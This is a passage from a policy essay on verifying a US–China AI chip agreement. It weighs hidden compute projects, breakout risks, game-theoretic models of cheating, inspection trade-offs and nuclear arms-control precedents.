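This is much cruder than the team's own model, and the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If a year of racing drew on all 100 million H100e used for research, rather than one company's share, the times in the middle column would be almost four times as long. A project with even 3 million hidden H100e, or 1.5% of the stock, would then need more than a decade. Comparing the project with one company seems closer to the truth because racing companies keep many discoveries secret, though they also learn from each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

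The forecast also assumes that few useful algorithms reach the hidden project. This assumption is difficult for Plan A because it requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research. The team accepts that a wholly new approach to AI would go straight to any hidden projects. It proposes getting most progress from larger training runs, which a small project cannot copy. Regulators would also steer companies towards methods that are hard to reuse elsewhere, such as large collections of training tasks and software designed for particular chips.

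Under the team's rule, a tenfold gain in efficiency that worked on the hidden chips would divide the remaining time by five, so 11 years would become about two. At the past rates of progress that *GATE* cites, a tenfold gain would take 2.5 to 4.5 years. Plan A is meant to slow that progress, so the forecast depends on how well regulators could slow it.

A participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make the forecast more likely to hold. Another expected researchers to find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. The usual evidence that this is possible is the human brain, which by a common estimate performs around 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about the same as one H100. A team member was sceptical, because researchers have had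 a long time to work on brain-like designs and have not succeeded. If someone found such a method and both governments knew it, each could secretly run many superintelligent systems despite limits on chips.

The team would worry much more about hidden projects if the deal came after AI could automate coding. The scenario stops new training about a year before that point. In Hamamoto's summary of the scenario's timeline for an open race, AI speeds up software research fivefold in early 2030, 25-fold by the middle of the year and 250-fold by the end of it. A hidden project that began in mid-2030 would start with the 25-fold tools and about half the year's work already done, so it would take five or six years instead of 11. Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028, in which case a deal in 2029 would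 already be late.

An earlier deal would leave a hidden project with more work to do and give a government less time to divert chips. But the world stock would also be smaller, so the chips already smuggled would make up a larger share of it.

The team also expects monitoring to stop a hidden project from using lawful AI systems for its research, but a project that stole a copy of one could run it unmonitored on its own chips.

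Overall, the team sees about a 10% chance that a hidden project would match the top human experts before 2040 without being caught. A reasonable forecast is that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach that level if it had 500,000 H100e, the deal came early and there was little leakage. A negotiator who planned for the team's median estimate of the hidden stock would have to allow for five years or less.

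### Hidden chips against a smaller declared stock

Around 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that countries need more inspection as they disarm. If two countries have 2,000 missiles each, one that hides another 20 has 1% more than the other. But after both cut to 20, the same 20 hidden missiles would give it twice as many, so inspections that were good enough at 2,000 missiles would be far too weak.

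The argument also applies to chips. Suppose negotiators wanted to keep hidden chips below 1% of the declared stock. With 200 million H100e declared, inspectors could miss up to 2 million without exceeding that limit. If the parties cut the declared stock to 2 million, inspectors could miss only 20,000, or two sites of 10,000 chips each. The scenario's 500,000 hidden H100e would be 0.25% of the larger stock and 25% of the smaller one.

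Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view that a hidden project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. That holds only while the open projects keep advancing, and Plan A would halt them from 2035, once AI matched the top human experts, until 2040. By the reader's calculation, the hidden project would match those experts about three years after the halt ends. With 1.5 million H100e, it could do so during the halt, unless somebody found it first.

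A member of the team argued similarly that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot in a world that had destroyed its chip fabs. By 2040 the project's algorithms might be 10 or 100 times as efficient, and it could be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else made no progress.

A critic replied that a hidden project would have fewer resources in such a world. A secret superintelligence would still need factories, robots and more chips to gain power over other countries. If few existed, it would have to build them, and other governments would probably notice and bomb them. Under Plan A, it could take over the vast numbers of robots and chips that already existed. The reply is persuasive about military or industrial power but less so about a pathogen or a cyberattack, which might require little new equipment.

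### Declared chips as fuel for overt breakout

A larger declared stock makes hidden chips less important, but it also gives any party that openly leaves the agreement more chips to use. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder.

Plan A would hold back algorithms from about 2030 but keep adding chips. Davidson calculates from the team's figures that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). A defector could also immediately use any published algorithms that regulators had banned. More companies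 and countries would have enough chips to try.

A reply to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips are available. For example, more chips cannot give the result of a week-long experiment on the first day. This is a good reason to doubt that a year's progress could fit into one day. But it also weakens the forecast about hidden projects, because having few chips would slow a project less. If ten times the computing power gave only three times the speed, the explosion in 2040 would be 81 times faster instead of about 600, and the hidden project with 500,000 H100e would need five years instead of 11.

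Plan A proposes to deter overt breakout through mutually assured compute destruction, in which a country that broke the agreement would lose its chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other country, much like licences under joint keys.

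Davidson doubts that this would work fast enough. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, a delay of several days in detecting it could be fatal. Ninety-day licences would be useless, because the defector would finish long before they expired. The defector could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed.

His greatest worry is that the other government would choose not to act because, as in nuclear deterrence, it would expect retaliation. If it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would expect to lose its own, along with the fabs and robots that would by then make up much of its economy. China would have another reason to hesitate. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If all the other chips in both countries were destroyed, China would go from having about half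 as much computing power as America to having a tenth as much.

Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A. Chip production would stop and algorithms would improve slowly, which would leave less computing power for a sudden race. The main safety drawback is that AI trained with more computing power may be easier to supervise, for instance because it can reason in readable text. The other drawback is that better algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to hidden projects. Developers could reduce the leakage with tighter security, methods that work only at large scale, and software that runs badly on other chips.

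The choice depends partly on whether covert or overt breakout is the greater danger. The AI Futures Project's own figures support Davidson's concern. The team member who estimated a 10% chance of a hidden project put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken by the same date at about 50%. The second figure is much higher, although a weakened deal would not necessarily lead to an explosion.

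Davidson also argues that adding chips later would be easier than persuading their owners to destroy them. The AI Futures Project makes the opposite argument about algorithms, because a government cannot take back a leaked idea the way it can switch off a data centre. A freeze on chips would therefore be easy to undo only if better algorithms did not reach hidden projects in the meantime.

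## Whether cheating would pay, and which terms change that

A government deciding whether to hide chips would weigh what it could gain against the chance and cost of getting caught. Suppose that cheating brings a gain G if nobody detects it and a loss L if somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the probability of detection is p, the expected result of cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

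This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

p > G ÷ (G + L).

If a country would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, in any unit, the chance of detection, p, has to exceed 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%, to deter it. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating even if they would probably miss it.

The probability of detection has to cover the whole project, until it produces the gain. If searchers have a 5% chance of finding a hidden project each year, they have a 23% chance over five years and a 26% chance over six. With the same gain and loss, a five-year project would be just worth trying and a six-year project would not. By the AI Futures Project's rule, a project with 500,000 hidden H100e would take about 11 years, which gives searchers a 43% chance of finding it, while one with 1.5 million would take only five years.

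Detection deters cheating only if the cheating government expects a response. If it expects the other government to respond only half the time, its expected loss falls from 30 to 15, and p has to exceed 40% to deter it.

The size of the loss depends on what the agreement was worth to the cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal in which one state promises not to arm, the other rewards it, and the reward stops if the first state cheats. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, the deal holds when

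[s + d × (1 − s)] × B ≥ s × A − k.

Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. B is the total value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race, A is how much better success is than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose B is 10, A is 40 and k is 1. To deter cheating, d must be at least 22% if s is 10%, and at least 63% if s is 20%. Monitoring therefore has to improve as secret projects get faster, for instance because better algorithms have leaked.

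B also limits the punishment, because a country can withdraw only the benefits it has given. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to restrict it would add little deterrence unless the agreement had first relaxed those restrictions.

### A model of two rivals

Aarne and Petrie analyse an agreement in which both sides can cheat. Each government either keeps to the rules or secretly breaks them. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the rules too, and an open race begins. The model has four quantities:

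- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI or a war between great powers.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win.

Losing the race counts as zero, and so does a catastrophe. The first side to defect can therefore expect

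U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D),

and the other side gets the same expression with 1 − P(W|D) at the end. The agreement is stable if the first side's result is below 1, because cooperation is then worth more.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and P(doom) is 10%. The agreement is stable if P(W|D), the chance that a government wins if it cheats, is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. A government would therefore need odds of about three to one in its favor before cheating made sense. The next table gives the threshold for other values.

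| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Always stable | Always stable |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Always stable |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 67% |

Where the threshold is below 50%, a government would rather race even if going first gave it no advantage at all.

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for U(W) as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. They based the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They went above 5% because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the future the researchers were asked about.

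The decision to cheat depends on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. Even if leaders thought there was no danger at all, the threshold in the example would fall only from 74% to 67%. If they thought winning was worth 2 instead of 1.5, it would fall to 56%.

The paper also says that cooperation is stable, whatever the first defector's odds, if P(doom) exceeds 1 ÷ U(W). But its own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − (1 ÷ U(W)). If U(W) is 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%, so this error makes agreements look less stable than the model implies.

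Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the threshold in the example would fall from 74% to 68%. Real violations also vary in severity, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model, and an agreement might survive the small ones. In the model, if P(doom) is high enough, no advantage makes defecting worthwhile, but in reality a state with a huge lead could spend some of it on making its AI safer. Aarne and Petrie expect their main conclusions to hold after these corrections. But U(W) matters most and nobody can measure it, so the model is better for showing what an agreement depends on than for predicting whether one would last.

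The model also shows a weakness of joint keys. When an agreement relies on inspection alone, a government that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips for forbidden work, which keeps P(W|D) close to 50%. Under joint keys, its chips stay locked. If China secretly found a way around the firmware check, it could refuse to sign any update that freed American chips, and American engineers would have to break their own locks while China pulled ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable, unless a short burst of cheating could be decisive. One remedy would be for both governments to sign an unrestricted version of the firmware in advance and leave it with a third party, which would release it if either side was caught cheating. However, both governments would have a strong incentive to steal that firmware.

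### Which chips the agreement covers

If the agreement required joint keys only on chips made after a certain date, the United States would keep about seven times as much unrestricted computing power as China. Washington would have little reason to hide anything, because it could leave the agreement openly and go on using its old chips.

China would value such an agreement at less than 1, because it would preserve China's disadvantage. If China valued it at 0.6, its threshold for cheating would fall from 74% to 44%. But China would have so much less free computing power that it might not expect even those odds, so it would be more likely to reject the agreement than to sign it and cheat.

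If the agreement covered every declared chip, only hidden chips would be unrestricted. Suppose the United States declared all its chips and China hid 660,000 H100e, the median estimate for smuggled chips. China would then have all the unrestricted computing power in the two countries, and US security would depend on how well inspectors had traced smuggled chips and monitored SMIC.

The United States would also have to give up a lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join. With the values in their example, racing would be worth 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.08 to that country, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. It would join if it put P(doom) above 17%, or if China offered concessions worth at least 0.08.

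### The dispute over existing nuclear material

Diplomats have argued about a similar choice for more than thirty years. A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate one. The mandate mentioned only production, but it allowed countries to raise the question of existing stocks.

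Most nuclear-armed states want a fissile material treaty to cover only new production. Pakistan objects that this would lock in India's larger stock, and it has blocked the talks since 2009. In 2010 Brazil proposed a framework treaty with one protocol on new production and another on existing material, but the proposal did not break the deadlock. Pakistan and India have both kept producing material, so the stocks in dispute have grown.

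A practical advantage of a production ban is that inspectors can watch the plants that make fissile material without visiting the military bases where states keep their bombs. Coe and Vaynman note that these plants are large, few, slow and hard to disguise. Chip fabs have most of the same features, so an agreement on new chips could begin without the long argument over a census of existing chips.

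In an agreement on chips, China would be in Pakistan's position. Its case would be weaker than Pakistan's if chip production continued, because new chips would soon outnumber old ones, whereas old plutonium is as useful as new. If the world stock kept growing 2.6-fold each year, today's chips would be 15% of it in two years. But only the new chips would have limits on their use. China would have reason to accept an agreement that covered only new chips as a first step if the United States committed to a date for including its old ones, and good reason to refuse without such a date.

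### Reasons to keep a reserve

A government that doesn't want to win a race might still hide chips because it fears the other side is doing so. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, which could undermine the agreement. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side is cheating, and that a secret reserve would then save it from a loss of 40. The reserve is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12 as insurance. With a penalty of 30, inspectors would need a detection probability above 12 ÷ 42, or about 29%, to deter the government from keeping one. That is higher than the probability they needed to deter the aggressive cheat with a gain of 10. If the government put the chance of cheating at only 5%, the reserve would be worth 2, and a detection probability of about 6% would be enough.

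Mistrust can also make a government break an agreement first. In the two-rival model, suppose U(W) is 1.5, P(doom) is 10% and P(W|D) is 70%, which makes the agreement stable by the model's criterion. Defecting first is worth 0.945. Complying is worth 1 if the other side also complies, but only 0.405 if the other side defects first. A government would therefore do better to defect first if it saw more than a 9% chance of the other side doing so. If faster detection cut the first mover's odds of winning from 70% to 60%, that threshold would rise to 41%. Faster detection therefore helps even when both governments would prefer to comply.

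Joint keys would also make each government fear that the other could stop its chips by refusing to renew their licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough, so that they could shut down a device only if they all acted together. With two key-holders, each could then keep its own chips running even after it broke the agreement, which would remove the fear but also much of the penalty for cheating.

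Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline set of rules for chips whose licences have lapsed. These chips could still work in a small cluster, or run models that both sides had already approved as safe. Another option is to require both signatures only for chips used in AI research. Under either arrangement, a refusal to sign would halt the development of new AI but leave hospitals and banks with the systems they already use, so a government would have less need for a secret reserve. But Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into the first devices.

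### Stockpiling while the talks continue

Before an agreement takes effect, hiding chips breaks no rule, so L, the loss from being caught, is zero. Deterrence would then require p, the chance of being caught, to exceed G ÷ G, or 100%. No inspector could meet that standard, so a government that expected a deal would have a strong reason to buy chips early.

Chinese buyers have already stocked up ahead of a deadline, importing millions of memory stacks in the weeks before the US controls of December 2024 took full effect. Talks between governments would probably give them much longer notice. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI data centres exist yet, but think governments may build them as they recognise how much superintelligence would matter.

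An observer could easily miss the stockpiling. Cloud companies are already buying chips as fast as they can, so a government could build a reserve without making total sales look unusual. It could also buy chips for innocent reasons and decide later what to declare.

Negotiators could remove much of the incentive to buy chips during the talks by setting the cut-off date in the past, for example on the day the talks were announced. Chips made after that day would still lack the joint keys, but their owners would have to register them and eventually exchange or surrender them. Anyone who bought chips during the talks would know they could lose them. The chipmakers' records would have to be complete from that day on, so both governments would need to start collecting serial numbers before agreeing on anything else.

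### Inspections that reveal too much

More intrusive inspections would increase p, but they might also expose secrets that have nothing to do with chips. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit arms. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but a state will refuse access that would help its rival attack or outbuild it. No agreement is possible if reassuring one side requires more access than the other can safely give.

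"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" finds a trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting a state's security in three sets of negotiations. The arms races involved accounted for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspecting his palaces would have revealed how he was guarded. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. An agreement on chips that treated every refused visit as a violation could repeat this mistake.

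Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they would show how few weapons it had. Its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and the head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside. They could not agree on aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers.

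A country might oppose a chip census for the British reason. If China had far fewer working chips than American analysts believed, an honest declaration would weaken its bargaining position and show Washington which export controls were working. The United States might not want to reveal how many chips its intelligence agencies have, or which companies supply them.

AI chips are more like aircraft than battleships because they have valuable civilian uses as well as military ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states that want to curb military competition without limiting civilian use. The same data centre can serve a hospital in the morning and train a hacking tool at night, and nobody can tell from outside. But private companies own most AI data centres and keep fewer military secrets in them than a missile base would hold. The trade-off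 between detecting cheating and protecting secrets should therefore be mild for a commercial cloud company and severe for a military or intelligence site.

The treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how limited inspections can check compliance without revealing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own weapons plants. The final treaty of 1987 had much narrower inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides knew this would miss some violations, but it was good enough. Counting the dies that leave a military production line or measuring the power that a classified data centre uses would work in the same way.

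If the United States and China needed a detection probability of 25%, and inspections at the gate provided 30%, negotiators would gain little by insisting on 80% and might lose the agreement. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying, though both sides would have to trust that its staff included no spies.

### What different terms would do

Negotiators can change the calculation by making cheating less useful, easier to detect or more costly. The table compares six terms.

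| Term | Main effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An early cut-off date | Lowers G, because fewer ungoverned chips exist | Affects chips that owners bought lawfully |
| Declaration without penalty | Raises p, because searchers have fewer smugglers to investigate | Rewards past smuggling |
| Exchange of old chips for governed ones | Lowers G, because fewer old chips remain for sale | Requires many new chips |
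| Caps on unregistered clusters | Raises p, because inspectors need only find the chips | Creates many minor violations |
| Phased obligations | Raises L as the benefits build up | Gives a cheat more time |
| Agreed responses to violations | Raises the loss that a cheat expects | Could punish an innocent party |

An early date matters because the stock of chips grows quickly. If a year's delay raised the gain from cheating from 5 to 10, the detection probability needed to deter cheating would rise from 14% to 25%.

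Letting owners declare hidden chips without penalty would help searchers most where private smugglers hold many of them. Suppose there are 100 suspicious sites, five run by the government and the rest by smugglers' customers, and searchers can inspect five. They have a 23% chance of finding at least one government site. If 75 of the private owners declared their chips, the same five inspections would have a 71% chance. The amnesty should cover only chips bought before the talks began, or it would encourage people to smuggle more while they waited for it.

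Exchanging existing chips for new, governed ones would give owners a reason to come forward. Nvidia's 2026 chips average 3.9 H100e each, so replacing 660,000 H100e with the same amount of governed computing power would take about 170,000 new chips, or 3% of the year's output. Replacing America's 14 million H100e would take 61%. Owners would get newer chips that used less electricity, and neither country would gain computing power. But the United States would have to sell China chips that it now refuses to export. In a nuclear precedent, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium between 1993 and 2013, and the United States bought it as reactor fuel. An exchange would not persuade a government that wanted chips because they were ungoverned, but it would make ungoverned chips harder to buy from private owners.

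With a cap on the size of unregistered clusters, any larger one would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what anyone did with the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100e. A government would then need more than 41,000 separate sites to keep 660,000 H100e without forming an illegal cluster. With a limit of 1,000, it would need only 660 sites. But the lower limit would also catch far more universities and small companies that had merely failed to register, and inspectors could waste much of their time on them.

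Phased obligations would let both sides test the arrangements before relying on them. If each stage brought a new benefit, such as access to better governed chips, a country would have more to lose by cheating later. But a cheat could use the early stages to break up its clusters. Scher and colleagues' timetable would place clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days. A ban on moving any chips from the first day would make it harder to exploit the later deadlines.

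Agreed responses work best when the other government would carry them out. If a government considering cheating thinks a penalty of 100 has a 10% chance of being imposed, the expected penalty is only 10, and deterring a gain of 10 would take a 50% chance of detection. If a penalty of 30 is certain to follow detection, a 25% chance is enough. The agreement could therefore start with extra inspections or the surrender of some chips, and keep harsher measures for serious or repeated violations. Aarne and Petrie add that a government caught in a small violation could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. Moderate penalties would also do less harm when inspectors made a mistake.

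### Three packages compared

Scher and colleagues' treaty, Aarne and Petrie's agreements and the AI Futures Project's Plan A combine these terms in different ways. American researchers wrote the treaty and Plan A, and ARIA, a British government agency, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's work. Chinese negotiators might value the same terms very differently.

The draft treaty does the most to reduce the stock of free chips. It would register and consolidate old chips, and let the governing council cap production at roughly the number needed to replace worn-out ones. Governments could buy chips from their owners, pay a reduced price for broken ones, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved theirs.

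According to the AI Futures Project, Plan A aims to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It accepts a much larger declared stock of chips, which makes hidden chips matter less and open withdrawal more dangerous. A commenter on the plan's announcement preferred a smaller one, as Davidson does, and thought that restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

Aarne and Petrie put more effort into making victory less attractive. Countries could share access to their leading models, cap each side's total computing power, or move all frontier development into a joint project. A country that had access to its rival's best model would gain less by secretly training its own. These are large concessions, and the United States, as the leader, would make most of them. Governed chips could also lose their licences if they went missing, so a government would gain little by pretending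 to have lost them. This would not work for old chips, which don't need a licence.

The packages differ most on punishment. Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres, a threat with such serious consequences that a government might not carry it out. Aarne and Petrie mostly leave the response to the parties. Under the draft treaty, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Sanctions could follow. As a last resort, any party could sabotage or bomb the offending site, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. The US and China both have nuclear weapons, and either seems unlikely to keep that promise if the site were its own.

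A government could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. They mention two stronger options: switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries.

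The draft treaty's most serious weakness is how it authorises inspections. A challenge inspection, which a party can request at a site it suspects, would need consensus in a council that at first includes only the United States and China, so either government could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

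With only two members, the equivalent rule would let an inspection proceed unless both objected. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would prevent harassment. In the earlier example of 5,000 industrial sites, where analysts had flagged the most suspicious, 20 visits would have about a 77% chance of finding at least one of 20 hidden data centres. If there were only one hidden data centre, the chance would be 7% a year, or 31% over five years. That would be just enough for a loss of 30 to deter cheating for a gain of 10, if the project took five years and the owner could not move the chips before the inspectors arrived.
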